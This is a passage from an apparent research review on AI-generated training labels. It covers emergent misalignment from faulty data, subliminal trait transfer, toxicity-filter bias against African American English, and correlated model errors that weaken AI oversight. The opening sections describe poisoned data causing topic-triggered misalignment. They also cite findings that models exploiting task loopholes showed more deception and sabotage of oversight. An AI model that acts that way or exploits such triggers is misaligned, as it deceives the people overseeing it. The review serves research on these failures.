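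Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 answers each. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, but for health advice it appeared when only 25% of the answers contained subtle errors. The internal feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still passed the ordinary test. The researchers caution that 25% isn't a safe limit, because deliberate poisoning can work with much less.

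In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested mixtures of good and bad data in coding, finance, health and law. They call the effects of 10–25% bad data insignificant in the results section, but contradict this in the conclusion by describing a dramatic drop at 10%. They describe the curves as showing noticeable misalignment only above 75% bad data, and none for mixed coding data.

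A low average can hide a problem in one part of the data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. Whatever the mixture, the trained models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but they gave some when a question hinted at the subject of the bad recipes. Owain Evans, whose team ran the test, told Qureshi (2026) that the model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

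Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers. But according to Evans, models repaired with good data often misbehave again when a prompt resembles the original bad examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a reader could find the faults in the training examples, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup, in which a language model is instructed, for example, to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. In another version, a preference for owls passed to the student even after the researchers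 had filtered out numbers associated with owls.

The effect depends on the labeler and the student having the same starting model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the labeler's parameters have moved by Δ from the starting point. For small movements, its outputs have moved by J × Δ, where J records how each output responds to each parameter. A student that begins at the same point and tries to match those outputs first moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the labeler's own is

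Δᵀ × JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Any data on which the labeler's outputs have changed at all therefore pull the student toward the labeler, whatever the data are about. If the student starts from a different model, J and Δ no longer describe it and the argument fails.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step of training. The effects of later steps can still accumulate. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which a student model was trained only to match outputs unrelated to the digits. It went on to recognize 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for guessing, and single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. In that experiment, 78% of training steps moved the student slightly toward recognizing digits.

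The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in three open models when training adjusted all of their parameters. Transfer did appear with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on, but only when the optimizer adapted its step sizes. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

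None of these experiments used yes-or-no labels on messages written by people. A labeler has far less opportunity to pass on a trait through such labels than through text or numbers it generates itself. The risk is more plausible when one model writes the training data for a successor built from the same starting model.

### Deliberate faults and ordinary mistakes

Most evidence that faults in training data have effects beyond the labeled concept comes from data that researchers deliberately made faulty. The effects are milder when the faults arose in more ordinary ways.

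| Source of the fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Models instructed to write insecure code or bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| A grader instructed to reward inaccurate answers | Broad misalignment |
| Loopholes in real coding tasks that a model learned to exploit | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Ordinary human-written training data | Misalignment only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model already slightly misaligned |
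| Ordinary human preferences between responses | Reward models that overvalue jargon and vagueness |

The middle three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Betley and colleagues reviewed the follow-up studies, noted that most used data that was at least partly machine-made, and called for tests on data that no model had written.

The company's labeling errors are ordinary mistakes. Marking "No, wrong cable" as disrespectful is a misjudgment with no sign of malice, and only 4% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Over-optimization is the more likely danger, because it requires only a score with regular mistakes and a chatbot trained to raise it. Still, the low overall error rate offers limited reassurance, because 60% of the labels on blunt but friendly messages are wrong. The recipe experiment showed that deliberately bad examples concentrated in one subject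 can cause trouble around that subject alone, but it did not test whether honest mistakes do the same.

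## What has been measured for concepts such as harm and fairness?

The blunt but friendly messages are hypothetical, but toxicity detectors have made a similar mistake with African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans. Annotators who didn't know the dialect often marked ordinary remarks as offensive. Classifiers learned to do the same, and developers used similar classifiers to filter training data and to steer what language models write. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers measured the effects at each stage. The models they tested are old, but toxicity filters are still in use, including those carried over from Apertus to its successor.

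### Labels for African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets labeled by crowd workers in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model built from 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data. In a collection of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the other collection, of about 100,000 tweets, that probability correlated at 0.35 with the label "abusive".

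These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. Some of those terms have friendly uses in AAE, so the search may have picked up an unusual mix of tweets. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which new workers rated 1,351 of the tweets. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race.

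| Share of ratings that called an AAE tweet offensive | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could be offensive to anyone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Offensive to you" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Most of these drops are statistically reliable, but the one from 26.9% to 23.2% is not. Three-quarters of the workers identified as white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the experiment shows that adding a line of context can change a large share of the labels on the same tweets.

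Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it wrongly labeled a tweet offensive or abusive, treating the annotators' labels as correct.

| Training data | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | White-aligned tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection ("offensive") | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection ("abusive") | 26.0% | 4.5% |

"White-aligned" tweets are worded in a way typical of white Americans' tweets. The first row shows amplification in the student, because the classifier flagged almost half of the AAE tweets that the annotators had not called offensive. These false positives made up at least two-thirds of its errors on AAE, so it called more AAE tweets offensive than the annotators had. The company's smoothing student makes the same kind of mistake when it extends the majority label to every blunt message.

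Comparing accuracy between dialects would have hidden the problem. The first classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Judging from the published error rates, annotators had labeled roughly nine in ten AAE test tweets offensive, so a classifier that labeled nearly every AAE tweet offensive would score well on them.

The difference also appeared in tweets from outside the two collections. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For tweets by users who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white users. Sap and colleagues count these gaps as bias because they assume, without testing it, that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average.

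### Language models trained to avoid toxicity

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. One trained the model further on nontoxic comments. Two steered its word choices, PPLM with a toxicity classifier and GeDi with a second language model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic. All four depended on human toxicity labels for online comments.

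After detoxification with PPLM, the model predicted nontoxic tweets less well, especially those that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Its perplexity rose 4.3-fold on those tweets and 2.1-fold on white-aligned ones. Part of the increase probably came from using methods trained on comments rather than tweets, but that wouldn't obviously explain the difference between groups.

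For dialect, the researchers used matched tweets with the same content in AAE and white-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAE versions before detoxification, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased the strength of GeDi. A developer who turned up the filter to be safe would therefore have made the model nearly useless for AAE long before white-aligned English.

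Crowd workers rated continuations from all four detoxification methods as less toxic than those from plain GPT-2. They also rated the detoxified models lower on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in AAE. They preferred the GeDi model for staying on topic half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones.

The bias appeared even though Xu and colleagues had removed comments that 10% to 50% of annotators called toxic, so that disagreement would not interfere with the methods. Discarding disputed comments removes many borderline ones, but it keeps comments that most annotators misread in the same way.

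In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested filtering at the scale developers use to prepare training data. They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, with Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Google's sister company Jigsaw trained on annotated online comments. They then removed documents above a chosen score and trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest.

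The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, although only 0.6% had a score of 0.5 or more. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 (lower is better), but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about female actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. The original model did not have these gaps, so the filter must have introduced them.

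AAE was different because the unfiltered model already handled it badly, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 for white-aligned tweets. The model had seen little AAE, which makes up only about 0.07% of C4, and filtering widened the gap in loss.

### Why the remaining alarms are mostly false

People judged outputs to be less toxic after detoxification. But Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, people considered most of the outputs with the highest Perspective toxicity scores harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

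A fall in real toxicity can produce this pattern even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, the classifier flags 90 of them and 18 harmless ones, so one in six flagged outputs is harmless. If training cuts the number of toxic outputs to 5, the classifier flags 4 or 5 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so about four in five flagged outputs are harmless. Training the model further to reduce flags would then mostly remove harmless text, and identity terms would be among the first things removed.

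The classifier also gave a misleading comparison between dialects. After filtering, it estimated a 22% chance that at least one of 25 continuations of an AAE prompt would be toxic, compared with 14% for a white-aligned prompt. Human raters found average toxicity of 0.02 for AAE prompts and 0.04 for white-aligned prompts, a difference well within the margin of error. A company that used the same classifier to filter the data and test the result could easily mistake a fault in the classifier for one in its language model.

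Loss can be misleading in the other direction. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's outputs lets through at least a share ε of every kind of text, it can't raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by more than

−(log ε) / n.

If a filter discarded nine out of ten passages about female actors and nothing else, the loss on those passages would rise by at most 0.023 for passages of 100 tokens, compared with a typical loss of 3.4. Readers would notice that women had almost vanished from the output, even though the loss had barely changed.

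None of these experiments followed one set of labels through every stage. Sap and colleagues studied labels for tweets, Xu and colleagues used labels for comments, and Welbl and colleagues used the scores of a finished classifier. They found the same bias at each stage in different data, which is good evidence that the chain is real. But the experiments can't show how much of the final loss in quality came from the original annotators and how much came from later choices, such as a strict filter or too little AAE in the training text.

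### Top scores for bad answers

UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI feedback, shows a different kind of failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists 63,932 prompts and 17 models, with answers from about four models for each prompt. GPT-4 rated each answer on several aspects, wrote a critique and gave an overall score out of 10. Developers used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then used the pairs to train chatbots, including Zephyr, an open model from Hugging Face.

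Argilla, which makes software for inspecting datasets, found the fault while preparing the data for its own chatbot, Notus. Its staff sorted the preferred answers by overall score, read some of the highest-scoring ones, and noticed that they were bad. When they compared GPT-4's critiques with its scores, they found very negative critiques of answers scored 10. A quick search found hundreds of such cases, and the team later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. They reported it to the maintainers of UltraFeedback and the team behind Zephyr.

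The critiques suggest that GPT-4 had judged these answers correctly and only the number was wrong. If each case involved a different answer, the fault affected less than 1% of the roughly 260,000 answers. But 10 is the highest possible score, so a bad answer wrongly given a 10 ranks first for its prompt or ties for first. If the faulty scores fell on different prompts, about 3% of prompts would be affected. A random sample of 100 answers would have had nearly an even chance of containing no faulty scores, but sorting by score put the faulty ones at the top of the screen.

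Argilla began correcting the original dataset and meanwhile trained Notus on preferences derived from the separate aspect ratings, which bypassed the faulty score. This was a sensible repair, but it doesn't isolate the harm done by the faulty scores, because switching to the aspect ratings also changes the ranking of many answers whose scores weren't faulty. A difference between Notus and Zephyr could therefore come from the new ranking method as easily as from removing the errors.

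### One verdict for several values

Correcting the scores does not settle what the overall verdict means. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used other reward models to score 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork, a general reward model trained without UltraFeedback | 73.0% |
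| ArmoRM, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| The part of ArmoRM that scores safety | 45.2% |

The study interprets the labels as one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal measure of quality. UltraFeedback's categories make this plausible. GPT-4 rated answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and none of these directly rewards avoiding harm. A labeler could apply all four perfectly and still rate a clear, truthful answer to a dangerous question above a refusal.

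Agreement of 45.2% is close to 50%, although guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% only about 3% of the time. If the labels consistently favored dangerous answers, agreement would be much lower. Many prompts in the dataset also have little to do with safety, such as requests to translate a sentence or to talk like Shrek, and a safety score is little help in judging which answer to those is better. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a developer who trains on these labels will learn very little about safety from them. A better test of the compromise would use only pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other is safer.

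### What counts as an error when people disagree

The safety scorer in that study and GPT-4 can give the same pair opposite labels and both be correct by their own standards. Toxicity labels have the same problem. Perspective's definition covers language "likely to make someone leave a discussion", but doesn't specify who. Workers in Sap and colleagues' experiment were far more likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend someone than that it offended them, and they could have answered both questions honestly.

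An error can mean a label that departs from the majority view, from a written policy, or from the view of a particular group. For many messages, all three standards give the same label. But suppose the company's users belong to two groups. Group A makes up 70% of users, and 10% of its members mind any given blunt but friendly message. Group B makes up the other 30%, and 80% of its members mind. Overall, 31% of users mind each message, so the majority considers it respectful.

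The company's labeler marks 30,000 of the 50,000 blunt messages as disrespectful, and the smoothing student marks all of them. The standard used to judge the labels determines whether the student has amplified the labeler's mistakes or corrected them.

| Standard | Labeler's errors | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all users | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Guidelines that require greetings and thanks | 20,000 | 0 |
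| Majority of group B | 20,000 | 0 |

An error rate therefore has no clear meaning until the developer chooses a standard. The company's guidelines match group B's judgments here, but they could equally have differed from everyone's.

Most datasets keep one label per item, which hides the choice of whose standard to apply. Suppose three randomly chosen users judge each blunt message and the company records the majority vote. About 23% of the messages would get the label "disrespectful", and since every message is equally controversial, which ones did would depend on who happened to judge them. If all the judges came from group A, the share would be 3%, and if they all came from group B, 90%. A company that hires its annotators mostly from one group therefore unintentionally adopts that group's standard.

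In the mixed case, the 23% would look just like random label error, because nothing in the text predicts which messages get the minority label. A student that smooths over similar messages would therefore mark all of them respectful. Under the theory of self-training, this would be a successful correction. But the student would have removed the honest opinion of most people in group B, and the final dataset would contain no record of it.

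Raters disagree about toxicity often enough for this to matter. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

and got 0.49 for the outputs of their unfiltered model. Their raters therefore disagreed about half as much as they would have by rating at random. Some of that was probably carelessness, but the researchers also list sarcasm and political discontent among the things that people from different backgrounds judge differently.

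Recording how the votes split keeps more information than recording only the majority label. Welbl and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the share of annotators who had called a comment toxic. For the blunt messages, such a classifier could learn that 31% of annotators objected, but not that the objections came mainly from group B.

Later training can still discard the minority view, just as it can turn a slight preference for jargon into a habit. If 69% of users prefer a blunt reply to a padded one and the chatbot originally wrote both equally often, ideal training with τ at 0.1 would make more than 99.9% of its replies blunt, even if the reward model had the proportions exactly right. To avoid this, the company would need separate scores for the two groups or a chatbot that adapts to each user.

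### Where AI labelers match people

AI labels work well when the concept can be broken into narrow statements that a reader can check, as Mu and colleagues did for refusals. Wen and colleagues' chatbot did about as well on average with AI labels as with human ones. In both cases, AI labels replaced much of the human work with little or no measured loss in performance.

Agreement varies more for broad judgments. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained partly on 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless one. Training on these pairs clearly taught the model something about harm. Before it, the model scored a harmless response 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. Afterwards, it scored the harmless response 2.09 points higher.

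In 26% of pairs, the trained model preferred the response that people had rejected, even though these pairs were in its training data. The researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo to label every response for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared its preferences with the human ones.

| Did the reward model agree with people? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
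| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

The two models were trained separately but tended to disagree with the same human labels. Revel and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy pairs. For example, the reward model was more likely to disagree with people when they had chosen a response that was sexually explicit or revealed private information. Some of those labels are probably mistakes that both models were right to disagree with.

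But two language models trained on much of the same text can also share a misunderstanding, and Li and Cai's proof shows that agreement between the models can't rule this out. If a developer replaced the human labels with GPT-4 Turbo's, many of the conflicts would disappear and the reward model would look more accurate, whether the replacement had removed mistakes or a human view that both models had missed. To find out which, someone would have to judge the disputed pairs by a stated standard.

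### Judging research proposals

AI labelers do much worse on some expert judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences between two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored three proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

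Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched the view of researchers from the other pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tasks at the time, scored near chance.

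Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing. It did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Like the labeler's rule about curt messages, this substitutes a feature that is easy to see for a quality that is hard to judge.

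Noise in the experts' labels explains only a small part of the low score. Suppose each pair has a consensus answer, and the label and a second researcher match it independently and equally often. Their 77% agreement would then mean that each matches the consensus about 87% of the time. A model that matched 60% of the labels would match the consensus on about 64% of pairs, still far below the researchers' 87%.

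The comparison favors people in one respect, because the researchers could discuss the proposals before giving their final scores, while the models judged alone. But it may also disadvantage them, because the 77% estimate often combines scores from two different people, one for each proposal. When the same researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so the test can't show which judges best. Baig and colleagues think future models could match researchers.

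Models are much better at a related task where they can learn from results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a fixed coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score, an efficiency ratio of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models get no feedback in *TASTE* when they prefer the wrong proposal, whereas the results in *TasteVal* soon reveal a poor choice of experiment.

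The label in *TASTE* is also an expert preference, not a record of which research succeeded. A model that predicted success better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Nothing suggests that current models predict success better, but researchers couldn't tell from the scores alone. They would have to carry out both proposals in a sample of disputed pairs and compare the results, which would cost far more than asking another expert.

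## How much can filtering and cross-checking by models repair?

New expert judgments are expensive, so developers usually try to clean pseudo-labels with models first. They drop labels that look doubtful, let several models vote, rewrite bad labels, or have another model check them. These methods can remove most scattered mistakes, but they remove a systematic mistake only if some model or dataset in the procedure is right about the affected examples more often than the labeler.

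### Confidence thresholds and ensembles

The simplest filter removes the labels that the labeler is least sure of. A common measure of its doubt is entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability that the labeler gives to one possible label. Entropy is zero when the labeler is certain and highest when it considers all labels equally likely. An ensemble labels each example several times, using different models or different prompts. The developer then keeps the majority label or looks for examples on which the answers differ.

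Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested both ideas. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models to label film reviews, product descriptions, political manifestos and abusive tweets. They then trained RoBERTa, a small classifier based on the older model BERT, five times on each set of labels. In their version of both remedies, human labels replaced the suspect ones. The entropy filter flagged the most uncertain 5% or 25% of labels, and the ensemble flagged every label that changed when the prompt contained different examples.

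| Accuracy after training on | Reviews | Products | Manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 93.8% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| Labels from a model with 7 billion parameters | 93.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| The same, with the entropy filter | 93.3% | 91.8% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| The same, with the ensemble | 93.5% | 95.1% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

Machine-made labels did little harm on film reviews but lowered scores by 12 points on manifestos, and the classifiers did worst on rare classes. The classifiers also varied more between training runs. All five runs agreed on 82% of the manifesto texts with human labels but on only 30% with machine-made ones. Some variation is normal, and in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), two runs on the same full set of machine-made labels disagreed on 9.5% of decisions. Lu and Smith also found that adding machine-labeled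 examples stopped helping sooner than adding human-labeled ones, as one would expect if the machine-made labels contain a systematic error.

The entropy filter replaced uncertain labels with human ones but made no clear difference to accuracy. The labeler's uncertainty was evidently a poor guide to its damaging mistakes. The ensemble recovered between 57% and 84% of the lost accuracy, but people supplied the corrections, so the result mainly shows that unstable answers are good ones for people to check. The labelers were small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably lose less accuracy.

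In the running example, a confidence threshold doesn't help with the blunt but friendly messages. The wrong labels stay if the labeler marks these messages as disrespectful with high confidence. If its confidence is low, the filter drops most of them, as retraining on the student's own confident examples would.

Voting reduces the company's scattered mistakes but increases its mistakes on blunt messages. Suppose five labelers have the same error rates as the company's labeler but make their mistakes independently. A majority vote then cuts the scattered mistakes from 10,000 to about 11. On blunt messages, where each labeler is wrong 60% of the time, it raises the number of mistakes from 30,000 to about 34,000. If the company kept only unanimous labels, the error rate on blunt messages would rise further, to 88% of the roughly 4,400 that remained.

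### Why models make the same mistakes

Real labelers do not make their mistakes independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so upgrading every labeler can make their votes less independent.

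Shared training is a likely cause of the similarity between different models' mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so the models tend to learn the same shortcuts, including false ones such as "curt means rude". Later training may add to this. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable, and teaching them to follow instructions strengthens the trend.

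Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

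The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the expected 99.99%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

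Differences in question difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset, depending on how finely Kohli measured them. The answers counted as correct were majority votes of 100 people, and a third of the items were among those that people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That makes the test a fair comparison for a concept like respect, where people also disagree.

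Mistakes that models share also distort checks on accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

### Checks for consistency

Contradictions can expose mistakes without any true labels. If a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of the three judgments must be wrong, assuming the responses have a true order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found such cycles in 5% to 9% of evaluations by leading models, where each evaluation compared four responses to one prompt.

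To remove the cycles, the method has a judge compare every pair of responses and draw an arrow from each winner to the loser. A quick procedure then puts the responses in an order that few arrows contradict, and deletes the arrows that contradict it. The reward for each response is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The method needs no human labels and takes almost no computing time beyond the comparisons.

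The gains from this training were small. A chatbot with 14 billion parameters won 52.9% of comparisons on a test of difficult prompts after it, compared with 51.6% after training on plain win rates and 49.1% before either. Results varied by about one percentage point between runs. A low rate of cycles also does not guarantee an accurate judge. Of four prompts for the judge, the one that produced the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy, apparently because it led the judge to declare more ties.

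Removing cycles can't correct a consistent bias. Suppose a judge gives each response a score s and always prefers the higher one. If s(A) is above s(B) and s(B) is above s(C), then s(A) is above s(C), so no cycle can occur, whatever s measures, even if it is only the number of pleasantries.

The method can delete a correct judgment. Suppose a judge ranks three padded replies above a blunt one, except that it correctly prefers the blunt reply to the most padded one. The correct judgment creates several cycles, and deleting it is the smallest change that removes them all.

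Other filters use agreement among similar examples. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, studied reasoning about the effects of switching off genes, where expert labels for each reasoning step are scarce. They measured how much several automatic labelers agreed on a step and how much they agreed on the 20 most similar steps. They used the two measures to sort the steps into four groups, then drew a balanced training set from the groups so that easy cases didn't dominate. The results were competitive with fewer labeled steps. The method needs no expert labels for the steps, but the labelers had access to the true final answers, which the company does not have. If the company's labelers all misjudged blunt messages in the same way, both measures would place those messages in the most reliable group.

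### Rewriting labels

Filtering leaves fewer labels, while rewriting tries to replace bad labels with better ones. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, start with a set of unreliable example answers and repeat the following steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on, so that it cannot simply repeat memorized mistakes.
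3. Ask a supervisor to compare each new answer with the old one.
4. Replace the old answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised set.

The data improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. When the researchers replaced answers without any comparisons, the models got worse.

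Ye and colleagues compared refinement with preference optimization, which uses the comparisons to adjust the chatbot directly. In tests on math, database queries and safe instruction-following, small language models served as the unreliable supervisor. Refinement improved the larger models, while preference optimization brought little or no gain. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that preference optimization places on moving away from the starting model. When comparisons are unreliable, the penalty must be strong to keep training from exploiting the supervisor's mistakes, but a strong penalty also prevents the large changes needed to undo mistakes learned from bad examples.

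A study with human workers gave a similar result. They had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and less than a minute to make each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another later chose the model's correct explanation over that one. Refinement kept improving the chatbot over two rounds, while with preference optimization it improved slowly or leveled off, depending on the penalty.

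Refinement requires comparisons that are better than chance, but not a set of clean answers. Getting such comparisons is still a substantial requirement. In one study, the small models that acted as supervisors had been trained on correct answers, and in the other, people made the comparisons.

If the company used its own labeler as the supervisor, refinement would fix nearly all the scattered mistakes but add new ones on blunt messages. Suppose the two half-trained students mark every blunt message as disrespectful and make no scattered mistakes. They then disagree with 10,000 scattered mistakes and 20,000 correct labels on blunt messages. If the labeler relabels these with its usual error rates, it corrects about 9,900 of the scattered mistakes but wrongly changes 12,000 of the correct labels. The other 30,000 blunt messages are never rechecked, because the students agree with their wrong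 labels. Total mistakes rise from 40,000 to about 42,100.

### Learning when to believe the labeler

A labeler's internal activations may contain information about its mistakes that is missing from its stated confidence. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a small network to extract this information. They run the labeler on a related task that has true labels and train the network to predict whether each answer is right from the labeler's activations at the end of that answer. They then use the network to score the labeler's answers on the unlabeled target task, and train the student on the labels with the highest trust scores.

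In one experiment, the network learned from a large general-knowledge exam and then scored the labels that two small models gave to questions from five other multiple-choice tests. One model was right 43% of the time and the other 53%.

| Labels used to train the student | Student with 7 billion parameters (labeler 43% right) | Student with 14 billion parameters (labeler 53% right) |
|---|---|---|
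| None | 65.1% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of the labeler's answers | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Answers the labeler was most confident in | 69.2% | 85.7% |
| Answers on which two labelers agreed | 70.9% | 85.1% |
| Answers chosen by an outside reward model | 68.8% | 86.1% |
| Answers with the highest trust scores | 73.7% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 73.8% | 87.0% |

Student models trained on trusted labels did about as well as those trained on the same number of true labels. Selecting labels by confidence or agreement was often no better than selecting them at random. In multiple-choice tests, 98% of the retained labels were correct, but only 69% were on a set of very hard math problems. The scores also became less reliable when the answer format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess moves.

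This is the first of these remedies that could plausibly help the company with the blunt messages, because the labels for the related task add outside information. If the company had a few thousand accurately labeled emails, including some from blunt but friendly colleagues, the network might learn that the labeler's "disrespectful" label is unreliable when a text is merely curt. The filter would then keep mainly the correct labels among the 50,000 blunt messages. But if the people who labeled the emails also equated respect with pleasantries, the network would learn to treat the labeler's wrong labels as reliable.

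### Selecting labels with a verifier

A verifier is a model, program or person that decides which machine-made examples to keep. It doesn't have to be perfect. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good it must be for a simple classifier with unlimited data. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the selected data when

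(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, or equivalently p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The limit on the right is the breakdown point. The student learns the correct rule perfectly below it and the exact opposite above it. Real datasets are finite, so the change is less abrupt. Without a verifier, ψ equals φ and the breakdown point is 50%.

The theorem assumes that the verifier treats all examples of a class alike, so the company should apply it to each kind of message separately. On blunt messages, 60% of the labels are wrong, and the result depends on whether the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the labeler. The overall error rate is only 4%, which makes almost any verifier seem good enough.

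| Verifier, on blunt messages | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Breakdown point | What a smoothing student learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
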